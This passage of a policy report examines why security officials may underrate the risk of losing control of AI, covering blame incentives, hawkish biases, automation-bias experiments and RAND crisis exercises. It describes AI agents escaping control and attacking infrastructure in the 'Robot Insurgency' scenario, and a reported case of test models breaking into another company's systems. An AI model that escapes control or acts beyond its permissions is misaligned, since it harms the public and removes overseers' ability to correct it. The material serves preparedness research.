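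The incidents of 2026 partly support each side, because AI agents crossed boundaries that people had set, but people could still stop them. Narayanan has kept to the thesis and defended it in October on The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026). But in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July conference talk, Narayanan (2026) says the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Narayanan thinks people should take that possibility seriously. Events since 2025 have weakened the skeptics' forecast more than their policy advice, because resilience and better information are useful whether or not the forecast is right.

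### Planning without an agreed probability

In March 2025, Jim Mitre of the research organization RAND told a Senate subcommittee how the government could prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI) without first settling the debate over it. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) acknowledged that experts dispute when AGI will arrive and what will follow, but argued that its emergence is plausible and its consequences so profound that the security community should plan for it. He asked senators to imagine a company announcing a model that could do the work of a million elite programmers "at the touch of a button", and to consider what the government would do next.

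Mitre's five problems are a sudden "wonder weapon", a slower shift in the balance of power, weapons advice for people without expertise, AI systems that act as independent agents, and instability caused by the race itself. Loss of control comes under the fourth. In a video version of the testimony, Mitre named three jobs for the government: understand the technology, look for military uses, and prepare for contingencies, such as a loss of control or a surprise Chinese lead. An official who cares only about China could accept that list, because loss of control appears on it as one more event that needs a plan.

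*America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (Chorev and Predd, 2025) makes a similar case from recent history. Before the September 11 attacks, George W. Bush wanted to reduce American commitments abroad. Barack Obama was trying to leave the Middle East when the Arab revolutions began, and Joe Biden wanted stable relations with Russia before it invaded Ukraine. Officials could foresee many of the underlying trends in each case but mostly failed to plan for the hardest forms those trends might take. The paper concludes that leaders need to be ready to adapt their plans whether they are "bullish or bearish" about AI.

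Both offices can support a contingency plan because it takes effect only if a specified sign appears. The plan also names the official who will decide and what that official may shut down. The skeptical office can promise a drastic response because it does not expect to have to carry it out. The two offices can then argue about which signs would change their minds instead of how likely the danger is. Narayanan and Kapoor have offered some material for this by trying to make predictions that would show whether AI was behaving like a normal technology.

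Some preparations are useful even if AI never escapes control. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* calls these "no regret" investments. A headquarters that has practiced working without its AI planning system, for example, is also ready for a hacked model, a power failure or a vendor that suspends service. Such preparations take time. *Radical Optionality*, from the Institute for Law & AI, argues that governments need years to build the capacity to govern transformative AI, so they must start before it exists.

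Planning requires much less agreement than other measures, but it does require some. An official who put the probability of the danger below 0.7 percent would refuse even the cheap plan in the table. The staff who would write it also already have plans to write for Taiwan and Korea. And a response plan can't repair a strict loss of control. To guard against one, governments would have to act before they were sure, which would return the two offices to their original dispute.

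Wohlstetter concluded that "our plans must work without" certainty. Agreed warning signs help because the officer on duty then only has to recognize a sign, without having to be convinced of the danger. But Schelling described a watchman who sees something and hesitates because he knows his superior will be angry if he wakes a senior official for nothing.

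## Incentives: how blame and careers favor hawkish advice

Schelling's watchman hesitates to raise the alarm because he fears his boss, and an official who advises on AI can be in the same position. If she recommends holding back a military system and China fields a similar one first, critics can quote her memo. If she recommends speed, as most of her colleagues do, and the system later escapes human control, she can point out that nobody else objected. On this account, officials are punished more harshly for letting a rival get ahead than for ignoring a hazard that everyone ignored. This could lead even officials who privately worry about losing control of AI to give hawkish advice, which favors pressure, speed or confrontation over restraint.

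### Why blame falls unevenly

In *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, Weaver (1986) argued that politicians care more about escaping blame for unpopular actions than about winning credit for popular ones, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains. Politicians therefore keep awkward issues off the agenda, look for scapegoats, leave hard decisions to others or side with the popular position. For an adviser on AI, the safest choice is to side with the majority, because she can then share any later blame with them. Keeping loss of control off the agenda also protects her superiors, since nobody can accuse them of ignoring her warning if she never gave one.

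Career officials don't face voters, but politicians can blame them for failures. The Mandarin's *Politicians happy to blame public servants* describes a study by Don Moynihan and Poul Nielsen in which elected officials became more willing to hold bureaucrats responsible after seeing performance data, but only when the data showed poor results. An official whose caution prevents an AI disaster is even less likely to get credit, because there is no disaster to point to.

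In *National Security and Double Government* (2014), Glennon applies similar reasoning to the several hundred military, intelligence, diplomatic and law enforcement officials who, in his view, make most American security policy. Congress has to raise the money if these officials spend too much on protection, but the officials themselves are investigated by a commission if they provide too little and an attack succeeds. They therefore have reason to exaggerate threats, and security programs grow more easily than they shrink. The United States spent at least $3.3 trillion responding to the September 11 attacks over the following decade, or $6.6 million for every dollar al-Qaeda spent carrying them out. That ratio doesn't prove the spending was excessive, since a cheap attack can do enormous damage.

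Reputation, like blame, can favor hawkish advice. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith recalled that McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, gave him a friendly warning that he always advised against using force. Galbraith said this reputation left him an outsider on security issues. Les Gelb, a former president of the Council on Foreign Relations, attributed his early support for the Iraq War partly to "incentives to support wars to retain political and professional credibility". This is useful evidence because Gelb was explaining his own advice, but he said it after the war had gone badly, when he may have found it easier to admit to conformity than to poor judgment.

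Glennon's theory that officials gain from exaggerating threats seems to predict that they would also exaggerate the risk of losing control of AI. They may neglect it because of the remedy it calls for. According to Reason, Glennon says agencies seek larger budgets, staffs and missions but sometimes resist a new mission that would undercut their culture or efficiency. A Chinese AI program justifies a larger American one, while the risk of losing control may justify delaying the American program. But research on controlling AI would also bring agencies money and staff, so the theory explains resistance to delay better than it explains a shortage of research.

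### A model of the adviser's choice

A simple example with hypothetical numbers shows how far an adviser's interests can differ from society's. The adviser must recommend caution or speed for a new military AI system. Caution carries a 0.3 chance that a rival gains an advantage, which would do society 10 units of harm. Speed carries a 0.05 chance of losing control of the system, which would do 100 units of harm.

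Society's expected loss from caution = 0.3 × 10 = 3

Society's expected loss from speed = 0.05 × 100 = 5

Society does better with caution. Either failure carries blame of 10, but the adviser bears only 0.3 of it for losing control of AI, because many other people made the same mistake.

Adviser's expected blame from caution = 0.3 × 10 = 3

Adviser's expected blame from speed = 0.05 × 10 × 0.3 = 0.15

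An adviser who cares only about avoiding blame does much better by recommending speed. The table shows what happens when one or two of the numbers change.

| Change | Society's loss (caution / speed) | Adviser's blame (caution / speed) | Better for society | Adviser recommends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 / 5 | 3 / 0.15 | Caution | Speed |
| Adviser bears all the blame for lost control | 3 / 5 | 3 / 0.5 | Caution | Speed |
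| Adviser bears all of it, and it rises to 100 | 3 / 5 | 3 / 5 | Caution | Caution |
| Chance of lost control is 0.5 | 3 / 50 | 3 / 1.5 | Caution | Speed |
| Chance of lost control is 0.02 | 3 / 2 | 3 / 0.06 | Speed | Speed |
| Chance of a rival's gain is 0.01 | 0.1 / 5 | 0.1 / 0.15 | Caution | Caution |

Shared blame is a smaller part of the problem than the limit on blame. Even if the adviser bore all the blame for lost control, she would still recommend speed. Her blame is capped at 10 while the harm reaches 100, because an official can lose her career only once, however many people a disaster hurts. To change her advice at the original probabilities, her personal penalty for lost control would have to rise from 3 to more than 60.

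The president also can't judge the danger from her recommendation, because under the original penalties she would recommend speed at any probability of lost control below 100 percent. If ten advisers facing those penalties all recommended speed, their agreement would reflect the penalties and still give the president no information about the danger.

Few officials care only about blame. Suppose the adviser gives weight *w* to society's losses and 1 − *w* to her own blame, measured on the same scale. Caution has an expected loss of 3 on both measures, while speed has an expected loss of 5 for society and 0.15 in blame for her. She recommends caution if 5*w* + 0.15(1 − *w*) > 3, which requires *w* above about 0.59. An adviser who weighted society's losses and her own blame equally would still recommend speed.

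The model favors caution because it treats restraint as removing the whole risk of losing control. If the rival races ahead anyway and loses control of its own system, society may suffer the same loss. With the original numbers, caution is better for society only if it cuts the chance of lost control from 5 percent to below 2 percent. An adviser who doubts that American restraint would reduce the risk that much could recommend speed purely for the public's benefit.

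### After September 11, blame pushed the other way

*Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) describes "accountability ping-pong", in which some critics attack intelligence agencies for missing a danger and others attack them for raising a false alarm. Critics faulted the agencies for failing to piece together the warning signs before September 11, and then for reading too much into the evidence on Iraq.

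They explain the effect with signal detection theory, which treats a forecaster's ability to tell real dangers from false ones separately from their threshold for sounding an alarm. Two forecasters can be equally good at telling unstable governments from stable ones, but one may accept many false alarms to avoid a single miss while the other does the reverse. Blame moves the threshold without making either forecaster more accurate. The National Research Council's *Intelligence Analysis* (2011) summarizes the resulting rule as "don't make the last mistake". By this logic, the first serious AI disaster could produce years of exaggerated warnings.

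According to the same volume, agencies often hold working analysts more accountable for following procedures than for being accurate. No established procedure requires analysts to assess the risk of losing control of AI, so they can leave it out without breaking a rule.

These findings count against the idea that blame always leads officials to play a danger down. But an official risks much less by warning about a danger than by recommending restraint. Glennon quotes the legal scholar Jeffrey Rosen, who thought officials had an incentive to pass along "vague and unconfirmed threats of future violence" to protect themselves from later criticism. Intentionally or not, the intelligence agencies protected themselves this way when they gave Congress a vague sentence about autonomous machines without asking anyone to delay a program. A government trying to avoid blame would mention the danger and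 still adopt AI quickly, which is roughly what the American documents show. But leaders who sincerely believed that slowness was the greater risk would write the same documents.

Fear of blame can also slow adoption, as many of the surveyed practitioners complained, especially lower in the hierarchy. An official who signs a system's certification may bear nearly all the blame if it malfunctions. Weaver (2013), in *Policy Leadership and the Blame Trap*, similarly concludes that politics dominated by attacks on opponents tends to end in stalemate, which in AI policy could prevent both fast adoption and firm safeguards.

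Hegseth's January strategy changes testers' incentives, because a tester who objects now risks being treated as a "blocker". This correction is sensible if testers were delaying good systems to protect themselves. But their self-protection also counterbalanced the incentives of senior advisers, and the public strategy offers testers no reward for finding a fault in time.

### Careers in AI policy, 2025 and 2026

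Glennon described a network of officials whose views hardly change from one president to the next. *Review of Michael J. Glennon, National Security and Double Government*, from the University of Virginia's law school, called the theory stylized and only partly correct because presidents keep ample power and control. Glennon later said that the image of harmony between elected leaders and the security bureaucracy had collapsed in the Trump years, according to the Cato Institute's *National Security and the Image of Public Harmony*. In AI policy, the pressure on careers now seems to come mainly from the White House. Basu (2026), in *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda*, describes the president's "accelerationist AI doctrine", which leaves ambitious officials little doubt about which advice is welcome.

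If the career argument is right, officials who urged restraint on AI should have fared worse than those who urged speed. There are few public cases, and most have another plausible explanation.

The most suggestive case is that of Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI. The Commerce Department chose Burns to lead CAISI, the government's AI testing center, but replaced him with Chris Fall during his onboarding, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*. A department official thanked Burns and said the department had decided to go in a different direction. MeriTalk relays a harsher account from The Washington Post, which reported that the White House had Burns removed after realizing he had worked for Anthropic.

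Burns had barely started the job, so he can't have lost it over advice he gave there. After the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the White House may simply have distrusted anyone connected with the company. Other specialists could still conclude that having worked at a laboratory known for its safety work would count against them, and researchers at such laboratories are among the few people who have tested frontier models themselves.

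Fall left within months. The Commerce Department gave CyberScoop no details about the circumstances, so the departure is not evidence of punishment for caution or anything else. Fortune (2025) reported that the center's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, announced her departure in February 2025, when staff feared layoffs. That was soon after a change of president, when many senior officials leave anyway. Such turnover may still weaken caution, because a director who expects to last a few months has little chance to build the standing needed to oppose a cabinet secretary.

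PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (November 2026) carried an Associated Press report that the White House had recently asked officials at the center to report informally to one of its offices. The arrangement could give testers a direct route to the president's advisers, but it could also make them consider how the White House will react before they record a result.

Perceived disloyalty is a competing explanation for dismissals under Trump. In April 2025, Trump fired General Timothy Haugh as head of the NSA and Cyber Command. Nextgov's *Trump fires head of NSA and Cyber Command* (2025) describes this as an apparent effort to remove an official not loyal enough to the president. The Pentagon gave no reason, according to CBS News' *Gen. Timothy Haugh, head of NSA and Cyber Command, is fired*. Nothing connects the case to caution about AI, but officials who fear being called disloyal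 will probably hesitate to argue against a policy the president personally backs.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's career suggests that talking to a rival about safety doesn't always bring a penalty. Bessent led talks with China on AI safety and national security, and he kept one of the most powerful jobs in the government. Trump ruled him out as White House AI adviser in September 2026, but said he wanted to keep him at the Treasury because of his strong performance there, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says Treasury's Scott Bessent will not be his AI czar* (2026). The AI portfolio went to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to DiMolfetta's *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (2026).

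Career pressure has not silenced disagreement among the most senior officials. Curi (2026) writes in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* that the president's new AI task force had to reconcile "fiercely divided Cabinet factions". But Cabinet members have more independence than the staff who write their briefings, so their disagreement is weak evidence of how freely junior officials speak.

### The cyber director and the outages

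Sean Cairncross, the White House's national cyber director, may have lost his job in November 2026 over a hazard that involved no enemy. Within a week, technology failures hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the NSA, and a network fault grounded flights across the country for more than four hours. Administration officials said there was no evidence of a cyberattack. On November 19, news broke that Cairncross was out of the job.

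Rozen (2026) reported in *Pentagon CIO replaces White House national cyber director after tech outages* that Cairncross was fired. According to Hanson (2026) in *Trump replaces cyber chief after week of Tech Chaos*, two sources told Axios that the departure was amicable, but two White House officials said that Stephen Miller, the new chief of staff, had pushed Cairncross out for lacking "strong cyber credentials". Two sources also said the timing would help the White House get a successor confirmed before Democrats took over the Senate in January. Lawfare doubted whether the cyber director's office was driving the administration's response to AI-related cyber risks.

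If the outages did cost Cairncross the job, the model's 0.3 is too low for some hazards without an enemy. Cairncross coordinated cyber policy and ran none of the networks that failed, but his title made him an obvious person to blame. No official has an equivalent title for loss of control. Creating one would give somebody a personal reason to worry about the risk, though that person might protect themselves with paperwork. Tetlock and Mellers warn that agencies under erratic criticism tend to build offices that symbolize a commitment and accomplish little else.

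### Generals, contractors and the lessons officials learn

Older cases are also less clear than their reputation suggests. In February 2003 General Eric Shinseki, the Army's chief of staff, told senators that occupying Iraq would take several hundred thousand soldiers, and the deputy defense secretary, Paul Wolfowitz, publicly rejected the estimate within days. Shinseki retired that June at the end of a normal four-year term, and the press had named a likely successor months before he testified, though people often say he lost his job for the estimate. Still, the public rebuke was real, and the story that he lost his job can deter other officers even if it is wrong.

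The prospect of working for a contractor after government gives officials another reason not to oppose a program, since they may not want a record of blocking a future employer's products. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported in 2021 that 14 large defense contractors had employed about 1,700 former senior and acquisition officials from the Pentagon in 2019. The figure doesn't separate AI work from ships and aircraft or show that anyone changed their advice, and contractors also have good reason to hire people who understand military needs. Employers in AI don't all want the same advice. A company may value an official who supported strict testing if it expects to pass the tests more easily than its competitors.

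In a study of Cold War crises, the political scientist Richard Betts found that, contrary to the stereotype of the hawkish general, American military leaders were generally no more eager than civilian advisers to go to war, though they tended to want more force once fighting had begun. Officers may be similarly wary of an AI system that could start a war by accident. But choosing tools for a war already under way is closer to the situation in which they wanted more force.

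### Fear or conviction

Hawkish advice can be sincere. According to an account Glennon cites, President Barack Obama once asked 18 senior advisers whether any thought the United States should leave Afghanistan, and nobody answered. Some may have kept quiet to protect their reputations, while others may have thought leaving would be a disaster.

Incentives can also make advice one-sided when no one is hiding doubts, because leaders may appoint and promote people who already believe in speed. Protecting dissenters would achieve little in such a government because there would be few to protect. To hear other views, leaders would have to appoint people who disagreed with them.

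Hawkish advice can also be correct. In the model, moving fast is better for society whenever the chance of losing control is below 3 percent, and nobody can show that the true figure is higher. An adviser with bad incentives might therefore happen to be right.

If career incentives explain why institutions discount the risk, officials' written recommendations should differ from their private views. Hegseth's strategy strongly favors speed, but few practitioners in the Institute for Security and Technology's survey did. Those practitioners did not write the strategy, however, so the gap may be an ordinary disagreement between specialists and political leaders. A fairer test would compare what the same person recommends when their career is at stake and when it isn't. This is easier to do with experiments than with interviews.

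Tetlock and Mellers propose that agencies separate estimates of probability from judgments about which error is worse, and then score the estimates for accuracy. An adviser would report, for example, a 5 percent chance of losing control of AI, and the president would decide whether that risk was acceptable. They also want people with opposing views to agree in advance on tests that could change their minds. An agency can't score forecasts of a catastrophe that may happen once or never, but it could score forecasts of smaller events, such as how often AI agents on its network will exceed their permissions next year. Tetlock and Mellers expect resistance even to this, because a record of forecasts gives an agency's critics more to attack.

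## Experiments and crisis exercises with officials and others

Nobody seems to have tested whether officials give different advice about AI when their careers depend on it. The nearest evidence comes from experiments, mostly on other subjects, and from crisis exercises about AI. Experimenters can identify the effect of a change by making it for only some participants, but most participants have been members of the public. Crisis exercises can have real officials respond to a scenario in which nobody controls an AI system. But they usually give every group the same crisis, so the designers can't tell which feature of it produced the response.

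### Biases that favor hawks

In 2007 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the political scientist Jonathan Renshon listed errors of judgment that psychologists had documented over 40 years, and found that every one favored hawks. The errors include overconfidence, blaming a rival's behavior on hostility when circumstances explain it better, distrusting any offer from the other side, and gambling to avoid a certain loss. They developed the argument in a 2009 book chapter, excerpted in Bet On It's *Kahneman and Renshon on Hawkish Biases*.

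Overconfidence is the bias that bears most directly on AI. According to Harvard Magazine's *Willing to War*, Renshon attributes it to people exaggerating their strengths, expecting unrealistically good outcomes and having an "illusion of control". An official with that illusion would underrate the risk of losing control of AI even if their country had no rivals.

In 2006, Dominic Johnson, Rose McDermott and colleagues studied overconfidence with an experimental war game. The players came from the area around Cambridge, Massachusetts, and were not all students. Before the game, they ranked themselves against the other players. Those who overrated themselves more were more likely to attack during the six rounds. The researchers measured confidence but did not manipulate it, so another trait, such as competitiveness, might explain both the high self-ratings and the attacks.

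The evidence on distrust of a rival's offers is stronger because the researchers varied who seemed to be making the offer. In the 1980s, Constance Stillinger and colleagues described a plan for deep cuts in American and Soviet nuclear weapons to pedestrians in San Francisco. When they attributed the plan to President Ronald Reagan, 90 percent of people thought it was even-handed or good for the United States. That fell to 80 percent when they attributed it to unnamed analysts and 44 percent when they attributed it to the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. American officials might discount a Chinese proposal on AI safety in the same way. Some of that suspicion would be reasonable, since a rival rarely proposes something that hurts its own interests. The experiment can't separate reasonable suspicion from bias.

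Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1981 that people are more willing to gamble when their options are described as losses. They asked students to choose between two responses to a disease expected to kill 600 people. One would save 200 for certain, and the other had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Seventy-two percent chose the certain option. When other students saw the same options described in terms of deaths, only 22 percent chose the certain option, in which 400 people would die. American leaders often describe the aim of AI policy as not falling behind China, which presents caution as a certain loss and could make the gamble of hasty deployment look more attractive. This is a guess until somebody tests whether the effect carries over to AI policy.

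A national security council may not correct such errors, even though its members can challenge one another. In *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making*, Kertzer and colleagues (2022) compared groups with individuals in three large experiments with members of the public. They measured distrust of a rival's offers, risk-taking to avoid losses, and the intentionality bias, a tendency to see harm as deliberate. Groups were about as biased as individuals, whether a leader decided or the members decided together. Diverse groups were no less biased, and were slightly more likely to disagree.

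The intentionality bias matters most for loss of control. If an AI system shut down a port by accident, officials with this bias would look for an attacker, and the findings of Kertzer and colleagues give little reason to expect that group discussion would stop them. However, real councils have advantages over groups of strangers, including expert staff, intelligence reports and members who have worked together for years.

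The best evidence on real officials comes from archives. *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision Making* (Jost, Kertzer and colleagues, 2024) examined deliberations between American presidents and their advisers. According to a 2022 seminar abstract from the University of Michigan Center for Political Studies, the data cover 2,881 deliberations from 1947 to 1988 and include estimates of how hawkish 1,073 decision-makers were. Presidents were more likely to choose confrontation when hawks dominated the debate, even when the analysis accounted for the president's own leanings. The study is observational, and hawks may speak up more when a situation is already dangerous. Still, it suggests that a president who wants a fair hearing for caution about AI should pay attention to which advisers take part.

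Training might reduce overconfidence a little. In a negotiation experiment at Harvard Business School, a group that had learned about overconfidence showed less of it and did much better, according to Harvard Magazine. But such efforts have succeeded only intermittently.

### What voters reward

Elected leaders also have to consider how voters will judge restraint. In survey experiments with Americans, Michaela Mattes and Jessica Weeks (2019) varied whether a hypothetical president was a hawk or a dove, and whether the president tried to make peace with a foreign enemy. Hawks had an advantage at home over doves in seeking peace, whether or not the effort succeeded. Respondents had more confidence in a conciliatory policy when a hawk pursued it, and they tended to see that hawk as a moderate.

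A president known for toughness toward China could therefore probably make an agreement on AI safety at less political risk than a known dove could. A dove who wants the same agreement has reason to sound tougher first. However, Mattes and Weeks tested how voters react to conciliation toward an enemy, and voters might react differently to a president who delayed an American system because it was unsafe.

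Voters also give leaders little reason to prepare for disasters. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra (2009) compared American election returns with government spending on natural disasters. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief but not on preparedness, even though the researchers estimated that a dollar of preparedness prevented about $15 of future damage. The study was not an experiment, so it can't fully rule out that other differences between places that received relief and places that didn't explain the result. The pattern may help explain why pandemic budgets lapse between outbreaks. If it also holds for AI, a president would gain more from responding visibly to a loss of control than from paying for a shutdown drill that prevented one.

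Research on blame partly contradicts the idea that officials suffer more for caution than for speed. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites studies showing that people consistently blame harmful inaction less than equally harmful action. An official who held back a useful system should therefore be blamed less than one who fielded a system that failed. But this depends on what people see as inaction, and if everyone believes there is a race, holding a system back can look like a decision to lose it.

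### Soldiers and machine advice

Armed forces often present a human decision-maker as the safeguard against a faulty AI system. The safeguard fails if people trust the system too much, which researchers call automation bias. In 2003 two accidents involving the Patriot missile's automated tracking and identification killed three people. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice when it is more reliable than one's own judgment. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian, according to Kahn and colleagues.

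*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then usually received a recommendation from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. Some of the recommendations were wrong.

People who knew a little about AI relied on it most. The estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20 percent for those with the least background in AI, 25 percent for those in the middle and 16 percent for those with the most. The description of the AI system mattered less. When Horowitz and Kahn described it as extensively tested rather than still in testing, the rate of changed answers rose by less than two percentage points. The advice was often right, so changing an answer wasn't necessarily a mistake.

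Horowitz and Kahn argued that the public could stand in for junior military personnel because they saw no reason to expect the two groups to perform this task differently. Later work by Kahn and colleagues casts doubt on that. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers, and compared them with 702 participants from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

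Cadets changed their answers in 14 percent of the rounds in which they could, compared with 23 percent for the public. Cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answers when the adviser had been extensively tested, but whether the adviser was a person or a machine made little difference. The young members of the public barely responded to either factor, and they followed incorrect advice 9 percent of the time in the easier rounds with AI advice. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets were less prone to this error.

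In their general views, the cadets were more enthusiastic than the public about AI's benefits but also more worried about its dangers, and they tended to doubt that it was more accurate than people. Earlier military surveys by Paul Lushenko and Robert Sparrow, which Kahn and colleagues cite, similarly found that respondents trusted AI but held conservative views about its use and oversight.

Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the difference, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. A simpler explanation is that the cadets were better at recognizing planes. They got 77 percent right in the practice rounds, while the public got 52 percent, barely better than guessing. People who can't tell the planes apart have good reason to take advice. The public also answered three years earlier, in 2022, and 293 of the 529 cadets invited did not complete the survey. Horowitz told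 Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

"Black Box Warfare", a larger study with a more realistic task, tested a replica of a real AI targeting system in two experiments with 2,015 serving Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were reluctant to rely on the system, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. When the system explained its recommendations, participants were less reluctant and weighed them more thoughtfully.

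The two studies are some evidence against the idea that soldiers naively trust machines, although people may be more careful in a study than in a war. According to early press reports, Israeli operators in Gaza had only seconds to review targets suggested by an AI system called Lavender, but Kahn and colleagues consider those reports probably incorrect. If security institutions discount the risk of losing control of AI, the cause is probably not that operators believe AI never fails.

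Neither experiment tested a system that had learned the wrong goal but still performed well. An earlier review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues quote, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. A good record would therefore make a misaligned planning model harder to catch. A 12-minute survey can't test this, because officers would have to use a reliable system for weeks before researchers made it fail.

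### RAND's robot insurgency

RAND's "Day After AGI" is the largest known series of exercises on advanced AI. Most of the exercises simulate a meeting of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis. Ten to 16 players take the roles of its members for two hours. A RAND facilitator plays the national security adviser, experts brief the players, and the group recommends a response. The crisis then changes, usually for the worse, and the group has to decide again.

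The team had run 52 such exercises with nine scenarios by October 2025, according to RAND researcher Girven. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI now puts the number in the hundreds. Girven describes the aim as preparedness, not prediction.

The scenario closest to this subject is Robot Insurgency, an AI-driven cyber crisis that RAND ran four times, starting in spring 2025. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a huge cyberattack that hits vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, and kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the scenario, players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents are spreading through computer systems worldwide and have started to take over factories, and their motive is unknown.

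In the first turn, every group debated who was responsible for the attack, and Smith and colleagues list possible Chinese involvement as part of the first key issue. Players considered China, terrorists and a rogue AI agent, and found that the best response to one could rule out the best response to another. They regarded an attack by China as an act of war and wanted to prevent further Chinese moves, for example in the Taiwan Strait, but they needed China's help to lock down networks quickly if an AI agent was responsible.

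Smith and colleagues did not count how often players investigated a loss of control over AI or set that explanation aside to blame a rival. The scenario also hinted at a loss of control, since the government in the first turn was already considering shutdowns to contain AI agents. Suspecting China at that stage would not prove bias, because states have carried out many cyberattacks and no AI system has ever mounted one on this scale. But a mistaken accusation would be especially harmful, because the United States would be mobilizing against the country whose cooperation it needed most.

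Players found some measures that made sense whoever was to blame. They wanted to isolate data centers that might be compromised, strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure, and prepare to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. But they doubted that the government could carry out a targeted shutdown, since private companies own most of the machines and many come from abroad.

Once they knew the cause, all four groups took the loss of control seriously. They all tried to attack the AI agents, with suggestions ranging from cutting off a data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. They also all wanted to cooperate with China, and suggested setting up a private channel for communicating about this danger before any crisis. Players still asked for ways to deter China and other states from exploiting the emergency.

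Players also tried to understand the AI agents as they would a foreign leader. They asked for a psychological analysis of the agents' intentions and for rules of engagement for fighting them. Smith and colleagues think both are missing and should be prepared in advance. The requests also fit the idea that security officials handle a hazard more easily once they can treat it as an opponent.

Only 17 of the 50 people who took part in the four runs were current or former government officials, and 11 of those were in a single run. The other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. RAND mostly invited people who had worked on AI policy or were interested in it, and its team deliberately emphasized loss of control. The results therefore show what informed people might do when someone reliable tells them that AI agents are to blame, but not whether a real council would reach that conclusion in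 time.

### Other scenarios, in Washington and abroad

When a scenario opens with a rival's push for advanced AI, players' policy preferences divide according to what they fear most. In Two Moonshots, which RAND ran six times, American intelligence reports that China will spend $200 billion to build artificial general intelligence within 12 months. An American company then claims to have built it and asks the government for help. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) found that players who played down threats to humanity wanted to hold back China or speed up American work. Those who emphasized safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with China.

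This resembles the choice that real governments face, but it doesn't show that belief in the danger caused the advice. A player who already distrusts China may understate other dangers to justify a preferred policy. Predd and colleagues could test whether it did by giving some groups a convincing briefing about loss of control and others a briefing on something else.

*Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes Viral Uplift, an exercise they ran ten times with 119 officials, analysts and other experts. In the scenario, somebody accidentally releases a virus designed with AI, which causes a pandemic, and several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Players gave the highest priority to better biological surveillance and early warning, which would help against an accident as well as an attack. They also debated deterrence and whether to restrict AI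 models or go after the people who might misuse them. Because a person released the virus, the scenario tests how players respond to an accident involving AI but not to an AI system out of control.

In 2026, RAND's European branch ran exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*). The officials played cabinet members responding to criminals who were using FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed model, for cyberattacks. In the second turn, an equally capable model with few safeguards became available for anyone to download, so the government could no longer solve the problem by putting pressure on one company.

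The danger in this scenario was misuse, but two of the difficulties would also arise in a loss of control. Officials spent time debating whether they were facing a national crisis because there was no agreed threshold. They also found it awkward to act against FlowGPT's developer because that meant admitting the government had backed the wrong company. Blame can therefore discourage action even after a danger has become public. The Canadian think tank CIGI also hosted a full-day exercise with the government's Privy Council Office in the spring of 2025. *AI National Security Scenarios*, CIGI's report based on that exercise, urges governments to start preparing immediately for the most challenging scenarios.

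On July 21, 2026, members of two House committees played a game in Washington about a cyberattack. *Red Kraken*, the account by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, opens with OpenAI's disclosure that models in a test had broken into another company's systems, but the game was about a crisis with China over Taiwan, set in 2027. An AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 past operations played Beijing, while the lawmakers defended ten targets, from ports to AI-based logistics software. The agent observed which targets they protected and attacked the others. Defense One (2026) reports that the organizers asked journalists to leave so that lawmakers and staff could speak candidly.

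CSIS could hardly have built a new game around an incident disclosed the same month. Still, its advice to intelligence agencies concerns only adversaries, recommending that the agencies use lists of warning signs to track adversaries' adoption of AI. But some of its technical advice would help against any faulty system, such as its recommendations that federal contractors limit what AI agents are allowed to do, practice returning to an earlier version of a model, and keep manual procedures ready.

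### An experiment that RAND could run

Exercises could provide much stronger evidence if researchers varied the crisis between groups. In Robot Insurgency, half of the groups could receive an early report that mentions Chinese hackers, and half the same report without that line. Each player would write down the most likely culprit before the discussion, since one confident general can sway the whole group.

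Four runs are too few for this. If half of all possible groups would suspect China first, all four groups in a series would do so by chance one time in 16. The 50 players don't count as 50 separate tests, because members of a group influence one another.

If the line about hackers raised the share of groups that suspected China from 40 to 80 percent, researchers would need about 23 groups for each version to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. That makes 46 runs in total, fewer than RAND had completed by October 2025. Finding enough serving officials would be harder. With about 12 players in each group, the experiment would need about 550 officials, while the four published runs of Robot Insurgency had 17 current and former officials in total.

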